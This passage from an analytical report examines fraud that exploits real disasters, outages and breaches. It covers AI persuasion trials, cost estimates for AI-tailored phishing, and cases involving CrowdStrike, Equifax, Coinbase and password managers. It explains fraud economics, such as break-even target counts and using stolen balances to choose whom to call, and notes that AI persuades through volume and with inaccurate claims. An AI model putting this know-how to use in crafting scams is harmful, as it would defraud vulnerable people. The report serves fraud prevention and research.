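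The payment rate is the weakest number, because none of these trials followed anyone from a click to a loss. Heiding and colleagues say that no credible estimates of it exist, and that their profit estimates are probably too high because they leave out the time needed to turn a click into money. Their results are also sensitive to the assumed wage. At the middle payment rate, an expert working by hand abroad lost $2.00 an hour in the 2024 version but made $1.20 an hour in the 2026 version, because the assumed wage had dropped from $5.47 to $2.25.

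The researchers also estimated that building the tool takes 260 hours of work, worth $16,120. A fraudster would recover this cost after 9,878 targets at the middle payment rate, or 45,860 at the lowest. This favours large operations, or a few developers who sell the tool to others.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, make this argument about cyberattacks more broadly. Attackers have had to choose between spending a lot of effort on a few valuable targets and using one crude method on millions, but language models could let them tailor attacks to millions. They add that a model's mistakes matter less here than in most uses, because if model errors make a tenth of the attempts fail, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the income.

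By the same reasoning, a fraudster who sends each person a different invented incident can tolerate many failures. A failed message carries some risk, since the recipient may report it and help others block the sender. But in Francia and colleagues' survey, people who did not intend to click were less likely to report more detailed emails and more likely to just delete them.

### Persuasion in conversation

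Many of the costliest frauds depend on a conversation in which the fraudster can answer doubts, so a trial of single emails misses part of what AI might add. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities that compared AI with people paid to persuade.

In the experiment closest to fraud, 2,888 paid volunteers each had a text conversation, typically about ten minutes long. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, and a control group talked to an AI about an unrelated subject. The volunteers did not know whether they were talking to a person. Each then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude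 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The group's experiments on political opinions suggest a reason. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Opinions tended to move further in conversations with more factual claims, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

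That last finding probably carries over to fraud, because it suggests that a false story can be almost as persuasive as a true one. But it is a correlation from arguments about public policy, which participants had little reason to check. Someone told that a thief is emptying her account has a strong reason to check, and can call the bank.

The size of the donation effect carries over less well to fraud. Save the Children is a real and well-known charity. The volunteers had only just received the £1, so they lost little by giving it away, whereas a fraudster asks for savings, often by an unusual route. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the effect may differ when the stakes are higher. Their volunteers had also signed up to talk, while a fraudster must first get a stranger to reply.

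When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect on donations. A fading effect would protect few victims of a fraud that needs only one payment. A fraud that draws out payments over months would need to keep the conversation going, which an AI can do at very little cost.

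## Fraud after disasters: COVID-19 and the charity scams of 2025

Trials that compare one story with another can't show whether fraud grows after a real disaster, which requires counting attacks and victims before and after the event. COVID-19 gave researchers an unusually good chance to do this because it affected nearly everyone within a few weeks, and the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March 2020 provides a date to measure from.

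### What the pandemic study counted

*Scam Pandemic* (Bitaab, Cho and colleagues, 2021) tracked online fraud from January to May 2020. Most of the team worked at Arizona State University, and one member also worked at PayPal. They combined several kinds of data that measure quite different things.

| Data | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| New domain names containing pandemic words | 467,323 | Interest in the subject, honest or dishonest |
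| Phishing addresses reported to two clearinghouses | 3.2 million since June 2019 | Attacks that somebody noticed |
| Source code of phishing sites | 49,306 sites | The stories the sites told |
| Emails that users reported to a financial company | 387,251 | Roughly, how much phishing reached people |
| Visits to fake versions of that company's site | Not disclosed | Probable victims |
| Posts on two criminal forums | 3,530 | What criminals talked about |

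A domain name is the registered part of a web address, such as example.org. Before March 2020, people registered an average of 155 names a day containing "covid", "coronavirus" or a variant. In March and April the average was 7,453, about 48 times as many.

Of the 467,323 names, 1,047 (0.22%) appeared on a blocklist, a list of malicious addresses that browsers and mail systems use to warn people. Another 774 (0.16%) appeared on a curated list of legitimate pandemic sites. Bitaab and colleagues concluded that phishing sites were only a small fraction of the *malicious* pandemic domains. This conclusion assumes that a large share of the remaining 465,502 were also malicious.

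The counts don't support that assumption. A list of legitimate sites contains only those that somebody has found and vouched for, so it could easily miss a village volunteer group, a clinic's page of opening hours, an honest mask shop, or a name that someone bought to resell and never used. The malicious share would be 99.8% if the list of legitimate sites were complete and 0.2% if the blocklists were. Together the two lists cover only 0.4% of the names, so the true figure could be almost anywhere in between. Visiting a few hundred names picked at random would have narrowed the range a great deal.

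The 0.22% is probably too low. Phishing blocklists mostly leave out fake shops, which Bitaab and colleagues found along with deceptive donation pages. Blocklists also lag behind registrations. On the two lists that recorded dates, the first report came an average of 3.6 and 4.8 days after a name was registered. Fraudsters can also use existing names. Of the 198 pandemic-themed domains in one clearinghouse's phishing reports, 44% existed before 2020.

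The jump in registrations shows a surge of interest in the pandemic but gives little indication of how much of that interest was criminal.

### Victims doubled, but few attacks mentioned the virus

The visits to fake pages are much better evidence. The financial company used the monitoring method from Oest and colleagues' study of phishing traffic. A "victim" here is a browsing session in which someone very probably fell for the page, whether or not they lost money. If February's count of victims is set to 100, January's was about 102, March's 221 and April's 171.

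January is normally a bad month for this company because of holiday shopping, but March was more than twice as bad. An ordinary seasonal swing is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, although the victim data begin in January 2020, so there is no earlier March to compare.

The pandemic story probably did not cause the increase, at least at this company, although Bitaab and colleagues suggest at one point that phishing lures had exploited people's worries about the virus. In their data, only 0.51% of the phishing sites had any pandemic content. Those sites would account for about one of the 121 extra victims in March if they drew an average number of visitors, and about 11 if each drew ten times the average. Among the reported emails, 0.02% mentioned the pandemic in the subject or text, and 0.43% had a pandemic word in the sender's address.

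Elsewhere Bitaab and colleagues offer a different explanation that fits better, which is that criminals sent more spam while people were using the internet more. Lockdowns moved shopping and payments online, so the company probably had more active customers, and a payment notice would have matched something they had just done. The number of phishing sites reported to the clearinghouses did not rise significantly, so each site must have caught more people. A few well-run campaigns, like those that caught most of the victims in Oest and colleagues' study, could have caused much of the rise without any change in the typical attack.

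The email reports only partly support the spam explanation. Compared with February, users reported about 6% more phishing emails in March, when the number of victims more than doubled, and 2.64 times as many in April, when it was already falling. People may report late, or a warning may prompt them to look for phishing emails. Either way, the reports don't establish that a wave of spam caused the March peak.

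The data also come from one company, as Bitaab and colleagues acknowledge. Fraudsters who copy a payment company's site don't need an epidemic to explain a problem with an account. Criminals posing as a health agency or a tax office would have had much more use for the virus. A keyword search also can't detect ways the pandemic may have helped fraudsters indirectly. Someone working alone at home, with no colleague to ask, might fall for an ordinary account alert that she would have ignored in February.

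The study shows that one company's phishing victims roughly doubled in the spring of 2020. It is weak evidence that mentioning a real event makes phishing work better. The event seems to have mattered mainly because it changed what people were doing.

Criminals on the two forums seem to have shown little interest in pandemic phishing, which was the subject of only one thread, or 0.7% of the total. Far more threads concerned stolen accounts for games, private networks and video sites. These forums specialise in such accounts, though, so they are a poor guide to what other criminals were planning.

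### Where the virus did supply the story

Bitaab and colleagues cite 54,813 complaints about pandemic-related scams to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in the early months of 2020. Losses totaled $40.13 million, or about $730 a complaint. Online shopping was the most common subject. Fake shops offered masks and tests that the large retailers had run out of, and some displayed current infection figures to look more legitimate.

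The pandemic helped these shops more than an invented story could have, because it made millions of people want face masks in March 2020. A fraudster can make up a mask shortage, but it matters only to people who already want masks.

When the United States sent out stimulus money, some people received it earlier than others and mentioned it on social media. Those still waiting had a good reason to look up their payment, and scammers set up fake IRS pages that asked for their Social Security numbers.

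Other sites targeted people who wanted to donate. One copied a real donation portal and invited visitors to support the response of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, through a registered charity. The charity existed, so anyone who looked it up would have found it, but it had nothing to do with the page, which stole passwords and card numbers without processing any donation. Visitors expected to make a small payment and receive nothing in return, so they had no missing delivery to make them suspicious afterwards.

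Similar donation fraud took place during the Ebola outbreak that began in 2014. At the time, the security company Barracuda Networks reported 700,000 scam emails asking for donations to fictitious organisations and 200,000 that used news of the disease to get people to open malicious links.

### AI-made images in charity appeals

Generative AI could not have contributed much to fraud in the spring of 2020. By 2025, fake pictures and fake charities both normally accompanied disasters. The evidence that the pictures helped the charity scams is thin for 2025 and only somewhat better for 2026.

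| Disaster | Suspect appeals | AI-made material | Did the AI material help to ask for money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles fires, January 2025 | Fake celebrity accounts promoting charities that didn't exist | Pictures of the Hollywood sign on fire | No mention in the state's warning |
| Hurricane Melissa, October 2025 | At least 28 donation sites, still under construction | Dozens of videos | No mention in the government's warning |
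| Mérignac fire, France, July 2026 | A fundraiser for dead firefighters' families | The fundraiser's images | Yes, according to a machine-written summary |
| Floods in Nepal, August 2026 | Individuals' own payment codes, presented as relief appeals | Flood videos and a bank statement | Police suspect it in one case |

During the Los Angeles wildfires, fake images appeared on X and TikTok within 24 hours, according to the image-forensics expert Hany Farid in NHPR's *LA's wildfires prompted a rash of fake images. Here's why* (2025). One caused panic even though the AI had misspelt "Hollywood" on the sign. In Marketplace's *Donors need protection too as wildfire misinformation and scams emerge* (2025), the technology chief of the security company McAfee described fake accounts in the names of Emma Watson and Kim Kardashian that promoted non-existent relief charities. He also described the Hollywood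 pictures, which McAfee had identified as AI-made using software it sells, but he presented them as a separate problem from the charity scams.

California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, published *Southern California Wildfire-Themed Scams* (2025) on 14 January. It covers wildfire-themed phishing, fraudulent fundraisers, malicious QR codes and people posing as government employees, but does not mention AI. *AI Deepfakes Fuel Sophisticated Online Scams in France*, an entry in the OECD's incident database, lists "fictitious donations for Los Angeles fire victims" among French scams involving deepfakes. However, an AI system wrote the summary, which does not show that the fire scam itself used AI.

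*AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica*, a report by the news agency AFP published in The Standard, describes dozens of fake videos that AFP found, most with the watermark of OpenAI's video generator Sora. They showed invented newscasts, sharks in floodwater, people suffering, and locals enjoying themselves as if the storm were harmless. The report raises the concern that the videos distracted people from safety information, but it doesn't describe any requests for money in them.

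Shortly before Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica, the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, warned that scammers were using AI-made images and videos to solicit donations. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *BBB warns of AI-powered charity scams in wake of Hurricane Melissa* (2025), it was unclear whether any of these appeals were specific to Melissa.

The donation sites are better documented. *Jamaica Cyber Incident Response Team Issues Urgent Warning*, from Jamaica's Office of the Prime Minister, listed eight lookalike domains, which are addresses that resemble a real organisation's. Campbell (2025), *Jamaica warns against fake hurricane relief websites, 28 identified so far*, reported that the count had reached at least 28 by 30 October. All were still under development, though officials expected them to become active within days, and no one had shown that they had taken any money.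 Their discovery is evidence of preparation, but perhaps not much, because 28 domain names cost so little.

A fire at Mérignac, near Bordeaux, killed two firefighters in July 2026, as Bordeaux Métropole's *Décès de deux pompiers dans l'incendie de Mérignac* (2026) confirms. Scammers then used AI-generated images in a fake online fundraiser for the families, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Images Used in Scam Targeting Families of Deceased Firefighters in France* (2026). An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which mentions financial harm before the fundraiser was blocked but gives no amount. This is the clearest reported case of an AI-generated image in a fraudulent disaster appeal, but few details are available.

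The picture was probably useful because it didn't exist elsewhere. A fraudster can easily find genuine photographs of a fire, but to show a particular bereaved family he would have to steal a photograph, and a donor might trace it to its source. A reverse image search for a newly generated image will find no earlier copy.

### A forged receipt in Nepal

On 26 August 2026 a glacial collapse on the border between Nepal and China sent a surge of water and debris down the valleys. It killed more than 1,400 people and left more than 5,650 missing, according to *How China and Nepal are battling flood rumours online* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Two days later police in the Ramechhap district arrested a 32-year-old man. According to Dhungel's *Man arrested in Ramechhap for faking Rs 120,000 donation*, police allege that he used ChatGPT to make a bank statement showing a gift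 of 120,000 rupees to the Prime Minister's Disaster Relief Fund, added his own QR code and posted the result on social media.

If the allegation is right, the man used AI to forge evidence that he was a generous donor, not to invent any part of the disaster. The forgery appeared beside a code that a hurried reader might take for the fund's, and it could reassure a careful donor who wondered whether the money really went to the fund. Police suspected that he might have meant to spread false information or facilitate fraud, and their investigation was continuing. Nobody had reported a victim.

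Others apparently did not use AI. Police arrested a second man, aged 47, accused of collecting money for flood victims through his own QR code, according to the Nepali news site Online Khabar (2026), which mentions no forged document. In SBS's *Nepal-Tibet floods* (2026), the cybersecurity expert Nittesh Bhatta attributed a rise in scams mostly to individuals looking for easy money, and less to organised groups. Such individuals are the most likely to gain from a tool that forges a bank statement in a minute, since they have no designer to do it for them.

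AI-made footage of the flood also circulated widely. Some posts claimed that one clip, of a bomb hitting a dam, showed the cause, but it had been online since May, months before the flood. Paula Dootson, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told SBS that mislabelled content is the most common visual problem for emergency agencies. Old footage is free and works as well as AI for anyone who only needs a dramatic picture. AFP's fact-checkers, for example, traced a video of the supposed collapse to a glacier in Alaska.

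### What a real disaster supplies

All of these frauds targeted people who already knew about the disaster. Fraudsters did not have to convince Nepalis that there had been a flood or explain why a stranger might ask for money. The Kathmandu Post's *Scan, tap, done* (2026) reports that mobile banking and QR payments raised over 10 billion rupees for flood victims in days. A fraudster who diverted one rupee in a thousand would have made over 10 million. The genuine appeals also got people used to donating by scanning a code, so a false code looked like any other.

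The same is true of fundraising pages. After the Los Angeles fires, real families and at least one burned church were asking strangers for money online, and a fake page only had to be as convincing as theirs. GoFundMe investigates pages that people report and refunds donors if it finds fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is that GoFundMe account legit?* (2025), but someone has to become suspicious first.

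An invented disaster has no genuine appeals. A scammer would have to fake the news coverage, the official fund and the other donors, and keep people in the supposed disaster area from contradicting the story. AI can generate many images and web pages, but it can't easily supply relatives who saw the disaster themselves.

Real disasters also leave people unsure who is in charge. Cal-CSIC's warning gave residents contact details for six organisations, from the police to the board that licenses building contractors. Someone whose house has burned down may hear from an insurer, a county office and a federal agency in one week, without knowing which of them normally phones. In France, fake firefighters asking for donations were the most reported scam during the wildfires of summer 2026, according to Boursorama's *Incendies* (2026), which also describes fake assessors.

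Nepal and Jamaica tried to reduce the confusion by naming a single official channel. Donors then have a simple rule to follow, but fraudsters also know whom to impersonate. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal Police warn of scams targeting flood relief donations* (2026) describes a warning, issued the day after the flood, against personal accounts and QR codes that use the relief fund's name or logo. The advice also needs to be exact. California told people to distrust web addresses that don't end in .com, .net, .org or .gov, but all of the first eight Jamaican lookalikes would have passed that test. Jamaica's rule, that the address must end in .gov.jm, excludes them all. California and Jamaica also told people to look for the padlock that marks an encrypted connection, but 72 of the 198 pandemic-themed phishing domains in Bitaab and colleagues' data had encrypted connections.

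The attention a famous disaster gets also helps defenders, because more people are looking for fraud. In 2020, US government warnings increased only after the number of victims had peaked, but in Jamaica the response team found scam sites before they opened, and in Nepal the police were making arrests within two days.

The Nepali police also warned of messages from unknown numbers claiming that a particular person was safe but urgently needed money. The police cited no actual case, but such a message would use a real, widely known flood to make an invented rescue believable, and the rescue would be harder to check. The police advised people to call or video call before sending anything, which is sound advice unless the person is among the thousands missing and can't be reached by phone.

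## Fraud after a real outage and real breaches: CrowdStrike, Equifax and Coinbase

Fraudsters mostly ask for donations after a flood, but after a computer outage or a data breach they tend to offer help, because the people affected are waiting for instructions from a company and don't know what those will look like. How convincing the offer is depends partly on what the fraudster knows about the target. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and most of the fraudsters who exploited it knew only what was in the news. In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax announced that intruders had taken records on 143 million Americans, so a caller could guess that anyone who answered might be affected. The criminals who obtained customer records from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which disclosed the theft in May 2025, had names, phone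 numbers and account balances.

### CrowdStrike: fake repairs on the first day

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on companies' computers and watches for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and corrected it at 05:27. Windows computers that downloaded it during those 78 minutes were liable to crash. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total, according to *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), a running alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Fraud exploiting the outage began within hours.

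| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases the faulty update |
| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike corrects it |
| 19 July, 15:30 | CISA warns that it has already seen phishing about the outage |
| 19 July | A fake repair file carrying remote-access software reaches a malware-scanning service |
| 20 July | Researchers have a copy of a fake update that wipes the computer's files |
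| 21 July | A hacking group claims the wiping attack |
| 23 July | Criminals register a new lookalike domain and use it the same day to distribute data-stealing software |

CISA issued its first warning a little over eleven hours after the faulty update. By then, people were posing as CrowdStrike support staff in emails and phone calls, and others were selling scripts that supposedly automated the recovery, according to reports CrowdStrike (2024) received. Some callers claimed to be independent researchers with evidence that a cyberattack had caused the outage, which added a false event to a real one. Customers could check that claim because CrowdStrike had publicly denied it and CISA had repeated the denial in its first alert. But CrowdStrike's own mistake had caused the crash, so a suspicious customer might have thought the company had something to hide.

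CrowdStrike's correction did not revive computers that had already crashed, so administrators had to repair them separately and had good reason to look for a faster tool. CrowdStrike found that someone in Mexico had submitted the criminals' fake repair file to the scanning service on 19 July, two days before CISA listed a genuine recovery tool from Microsoft. The fake file's Spanish instructions suggested that the targets were Latin American customers, and the software inside would have let an outsider control the computer.

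A fake repair file could only harm a working computer, because a crashed one couldn't run it. The most likely victims were therefore worried people whose computers were fine and administrators collecting repair tools. Administrators' accounts often have broad access to a company's network.

The Handala Hacking Team used emails to spread the file-wiping software to Israeli targets. Trellix's *Handala’s Wiper Targets Israel* reports that the group sent the company's Israeli customers hundreds of these emails within a week, and that Trellix's filters blocked them all. Splunk's *Handala’s Wiper*, by researchers from Splunk and Cisco Talos, notes that the group may exaggerate its successes, because at least one organisation has publicly denied an attack the group claimed. Neither analysis names an organisation that lost files to the software.

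CrowdStrike described one much more selective attack that used the outage as its pretext. A German-language page, probably created on 20 July, offered a fake tool for reporting crashes. The installer required a password that the company thinks only the intended victims had, so this was spear phishing.

### How many of the lookalikes were used?

Hundreds of web addresses containing some version of CrowdStrike's name appeared within days of the outage, and several organisations counted them. Barnett (2024), in *Three('s a Crowd)Strikes and You're Out*, looked at what each site displayed. Kim and a colleague at the security company Infoblox sorted the names by probable purpose. The table's other two counts come from Akamai's *Analyzing Malicious CrowdStrike Domains* (2024) and the Center for Internet Security's *CrowdStrike Falcon Outage Exploited for Social Engineering* (2024).

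| Source | Names | Dates | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 24 | Identified on 19 July | Impersonating the brand, though some served nothing malicious |
| Barnett | 69 | Registered 19–21 July | 26 had no live content, 24 showed adverts, 19 had substantial content |
| Akamai | More than 180 | Registered 19–21 July | All malicious |
| Kim | 194 | Detected 19–23 July | 60 probably for phishing, 27 for other malicious uses, 4 for spam, 57 defensive, 46 unclassified |
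| Center for Internet Security | 90 | Published 26 July | "Likely" malicious, leaving out names that CrowdStrike had registered itself |

Companies register lookalike domains to keep them away from criminals, so a surge in lookalikes partly reflects these defensive registrations. Kim and his colleague thought that 91 of their 194 names, or 47%, were for phishing, spam or other malicious uses. If the same share held for Akamai's list, about 85 of its 180 names would be malicious. Akamai may have had better evidence about its own names, but it doesn't explain how it excluded jokes, resellers and defensive registrations.

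A site can be labeled "probably malicious" on limited evidence. One site sold a program that would supposedly repair crashed computers, for payment in cryptocurrency. The Infoblox researchers suspected the program was fake because the seller had no link to CrowdStrike and had chosen an anonymous provider, but they did not buy a copy.

Official lists were no more selective. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Phishing Campaign Targeting CrowdStrike Users* (2024) listed "possible" malicious domains, almost all of which were on CrowdStrike's list. *Phishing Attacks Following Global Technology Outage* (2024), from the US health department's cybersecurity centre (HC3), listed addresses that email security specialists had "noted as registered". Two of them change "crowd" to "clown" and look like mockery. Another looks like Google Translate's address for CrowdStrike's genuine support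 portal, so a hospital that blocked the whole list might have blocked a translation of the real instructions.

These counts show how quickly people registered domain names after the outage, but none of these organisations published the number of people the sites deceived.

### Old frauds with a new story

Some of the criminals were already active before the outage. Trellix found that the file-wiping software shared much of its code with an earlier version by the same group. The older version prompted users to accept an unnamed system update, and the newer one offered a CrowdStrike update.

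In *Lumma Stealer Packed with CypherIt Distributed Using Falcon Sensor Update Phishing Lure*, CrowdStrike concludes with moderate confidence that the people behind the data-stealing software of 23 July had also run a campaign in June, in which they flooded their targets with spam and then phoned them posing as a "helpdesk". Akamai linked a page offering legal help with claims over the outage to a site that had offered help to businesses during the pandemic, through a Facebook identifier embedded in the page.

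These groups already had the software, web pages or callers, and the outage gave them a topical story. Nobody has published victim counts from before and after the outage, so it is unclear whether they tricked more people with it or just switched stories for a week. The evidence does show that rewording an existing lure takes less time than repairing 8.5 million computers.

### Equifax: a genuine notice that looked false

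CrowdStrike's customers had a contract with the company and a portal to log in to. When Equifax announced its breach on 7 September 2017, most of the 143 million people affected had no contract or account with the company, and no earlier letters or familiar address to compare a message against. Credit bureaus collect borrowing records from lenders and sell them, whether or not the borrowers have ever dealt with the bureau.

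Equifax then set up a new web address, made up of "equifax", "security" and the year, instead of using its main website. Visitors had to enter their surname and the last six of the nine digits of their Social Security number. According to Krebs on Security (2017), several browsers flagged the site as a phishing threat in the first hours. Some people got different answers on a laptop and a phone about whether the breach affected them. Others, including Brian Krebs, were told only to come back on 13 September, and Krebs got the same reply when he typed in gibberish. Some people test a suspicious page by entering nonsense to see whether it is rejected, and the genuine page would have failed that test.

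Nick Sweeting, a software engineer, set up a lookalike of Equifax's site the day after the announcement by swapping the first two words of the address. He told Larson that the name cost $10 and copying the site took 20 minutes (*Equifax Tweets Fake Phishing Site Following Massive Hack*). He wanted to show how easy it was. He labeled the page as fake in its headline, and it did not store visitors' data.

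From 9 September, the people running Equifax's Twitter account repeatedly sent customers who asked for help to Sweeting's site. Sweeting put the number at more than eight times in WABE's *After Promoting Fake Site, Atlanta-based Equifax Deals With PR ‘Nightmare’*. On 20 September Equifax told Slate (2017) that it had taken the posts down and apologised for the confusion. The people who wrote the posts did this for a living and presumably had the right address. Customers were much less likely to notice that two words in the address were the wrong way round.

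Sweeting's site received more than 200,000 visits, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, but only about 2,000 came before the story spread on 20 September. Most later visitors had probably read about the fake and wanted to see it, so the first 2,000 visits are a better guide to how many people might have been misled. Some of those early visitors must have been security researchers, but a criminal with the same address could have collected names and partial Social Security numbers from the others.

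The confusion continued when Equifax began emailing people who had signed up for free credit monitoring. By the account in a later article from Krebs on Security (2017), the genuine email would have done badly on the usual checks:

| Check | Result for the genuine email |
|---|---|
| Does the link go to the sender's own domain? | No, to a different one with a similar name |
| Is the linked domain well established? | No, it was a few weeks old |
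| Do the registration records name the company? | No, a privacy service hid the owner |
| Have browsers accepted the site? | Several had flagged it as phishing just after the announcement |

A careful recipient would have deleted this email and lost the monitoring, while one who clicked would have learned to ignore such warning signs. One reader who suspected phishing found the Krebs article but still had to ask in the comments whether the link was genuine.

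Like the Dell recall, the Equifax breach made an unfamiliar address seem plausible, and a criminal's address would have seemed just as plausible. Equifax would have removed much of the ambiguity by sending everything from its main domain.

People could not easily phone to check, either. At a hearing in October 2017, members of Congress complained that the call centre was understaffed (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Oversight of the Equifax Data Breach*, 2019). A later investigation found that the website and call centres were immediately overwhelmed, according to the House Oversight Committee's summary, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018).

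A week after the announcement, the Federal Trade Commission warned people about callers who claimed to be from Equifax and asked them to verify their account information (Roberts, 2017, *Here Come the Equifax Scammers*). The warning did not include the number of calls or losses. Such callers would not have needed any stolen data. The chairman of the House hearing said the breach affected about 44% of Americans, so a caller who dialled at random and told people they were affected would have been right nearly half the time.

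### Coinbase: criminals with the customer's records

The Coinbase theft affected far fewer people, but the criminals knew who the victims were. In a May 2025 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Coinbase reported that someone had paid contractors or employees in support roles outside the United States to copy customer information from its internal systems. The thief then demanded $20 million not to publish it. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to an arrest. It told the attorney general of Maine that the theft began on 26 December 2024 and affected 69,461 people.

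The thieves did not get passwords or the private keys that control cryptocurrency, so they needed customers to empty their own accounts. According to Coinbase, they wanted a list of customers they could contact while pretending to be Coinbase. The stolen material listed in the filing would make the impersonation convincing.

| Stolen material | How a false support agent could use it |
|---|---|
| Names, addresses, phone numbers and emails | Contact people who really are customers, and greet them by name |
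| Last four digits of Social Security numbers, and partly hidden bank account numbers | Recite the details that a genuine agent would see on screen |
| Images of passports and driving licences | Describe documents that the customer once uploaded |
| Account balances and past transactions | Choose whom to call, and mention a payment that the customer remembers |
| Some training material and internal documents for support staff | Copy the company's own procedures and wording |

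A false alert about a break-in to someone's account usually has to leave out details such as the balance or recent transactions, because the fraudster doesn't know them and a wrong guess would probably give him away. AI research on the target doesn't provide these details by itself, because public web pages don't list them.

Customers tend to treat private details as proof of who is calling, which is reasonable until somebody steals the records. Suppose that one in ten calls claiming to come from an exchange's security team is genuine, that every genuine caller can quote the customer's balance, and that one fraudster in a hundred can. Out of 1,000 calls, 100 genuine callers and 9 fraudsters get the balance right, so a caller who does so is genuine 92% of the time. If a theft then gives the balance to half of the fraudsters, 450 of them can quote it, and a caller who does so is genuine only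 18% of the time. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would also give a steep drop, and a customer who doesn't know about the theft has no reason to trust a correct balance any less.

Criminals can also use the balances to decide which customers are worth a long phone call. If a call costs a fraudster $20 in time and one in 200 succeeds, each success costs him $4,000. He loses money calling customers who hold less than that, and without balances he can't tell which ones they are. With a list like Coinbase's, he can skip them.

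Coinbase estimated that the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million, including voluntary repayments to customers tricked into sending money to the criminals. Spread over all 69,461 people, that is about $2,600 to $5,800 each, well above the average loss in phishing complaints to the FBI. The comparison is rough, because Coinbase's estimate was preliminary and included the cost of putting things right. Many of the 69,461 also presumably lost nothing, and if only one in ten lost money, the average for those people would be far higher.

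Criminals continued to impersonate Coinbase after the 2025 theft. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) analysed about 1.52 million malicious domains that first appeared on the scanning service VirusTotal between January and May 2026. Coinbase was among the three most impersonated brands, along with WhatsApp and Google, which have far more users. Criminals probably favour Coinbase because its customers hold money that they can send in minutes and can't easily get back. The ranking doesn't show that the theft contributed, since anyone can imitate a login page without a customer list.

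### Speed, targets and checks

| | CrowdStrike | Equifax | Coinbase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Companies that used the software, with separate campaigns in Latin America, Israel and Germany | Potentially 143 million people | 69,461 people on a stolen list |
| When fraud appeared | Within about 11 hours | Official warning about false calls after a week | Before Coinbase disclosed the theft |
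| What fraudsters knew | Mostly public news | Public news, with no sign that callers held the stolen records | Private details of each account |
| How to check a contact | Customer portal and known support contacts | New website and overloaded phone lines | Customer's own app, or contacting the company independently |

Customers could confirm the CrowdStrike outage in any newspaper, but the useful check was whether a message about it came through the company's customer portal. Equifax made it difficult for people who had never dealt with it to check whether a message was genuine, and its own Twitter account sometimes gave the wrong answer. In the Coinbase fraud, callers knew private details about customers, which made the calls seem genuine without any check. A customer who hung up and opened the app herself would have had a good chance of avoiding the fraud, however much the caller knew.

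The order of events also limited how much a public warning could help. CISA warned CrowdStrike's customers on the day of the outage, when many of them had yet to start their repairs. Coinbase offered to repay customers who had sent money to the criminals before the filing, and for them the public announcement came too late. The company had warned some customers earlier, after its monitoring detected support staff looking at records without a business need. An early private warning can reach customers before the fraudster does, but they have to be convinced that it isn't from the fraudster.

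## Breaches that never happened: the fake alerts to password manager users

In October 2025, criminals emailed LastPass and Bitwarden customers about break-ins that had not happened, whereas callers who posed as Equifax or Coinbase staff could refer to a real theft. Both companies make password managers, programs that store a person's passwords in an encrypted vault opened by a single master password. A thief who gets into the vault has the logins for the owner's email, bank and work accounts.

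### An invented hack and a harmful remedy

Criminals emailed LastPass customers claiming that hackers had broken into the company, and offered a new desktop application as a safe replacement for the old one. LastPass detected the emails on 13 October and denied the hack the same day in a notice, *October 13 Phishing Campaign Leveraging LastPass Branding* (Kosak, 2025).

Bitwarden's customers received a similar fake alert. According to ThaiCERT's *Warning! Fake Emails Impersonating “LastPass” and “Bitwarden” Claim Hacks to Trick Users* (2025), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency response team, the download was Syncro, a tool that IT departments use to manage computers remotely. The criminals then used Syncro to install ScreenConnect, a similar tool that gave them full control of the computer. According to SC Media's *LastPass, Bitwarden spoofed in ongoing phishing campaign*, they could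 then steal data and get into the victim's password vault.

LastPass regularly reminds customers that nobody at the company will ever ask for a master password, and Kosak repeated the advice. A customer could follow it and still install the fake application. The criminals also claimed that older installers had a security flaw. This gave people a reason to replace a program that seemed to be working and to distrust the copy they already had, which was one of the places they might have looked for a genuine warning.

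13 October was a public holiday in the United States, and Kosak inferred from the timing that the criminals were counting on thin staffing to delay detection. This may have worked a little, since SC Media dates the start of the campaign to the weekend and some customers probably had the email for a day or more before LastPass denied the breach. By then, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was showing visitors a phishing warning before the fake pages, and LastPass was trying to get the domain shut down. The criminals had already registered another lookalike domain, perhaps for a later round.

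One recipient posted the Bitwarden email on the company's community forum, in a thread called *Attention to phishing mail*, and found it quite convincing, partly because it had passed an automatic check of the sender's domain. That check confirms which domain sent a message but not whether the domain belongs to Bitwarden, so a criminal who registers a lookalike can pass it too. Someone replied that the team already knew, and recommended using bookmarks and, where possible, passkeys, a sign-in method that works only on the genuine site.

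### The 1Password alerts

Customers of a third password manager, 1Password, had received a more personal alert on 2 October. Malwarebytes' *Phishers target 1Password users with convincing fake breach alert* (2025) describes one sent to a Malwarebytes employee. The criminals claimed that 1Password's Watchtower feature had found the recipient's account password in a data breach. Watchtower is a real feature that checks for passwords exposed in known breaches. The help link led to 1Password's real support site, but the main button led to a fake login form.

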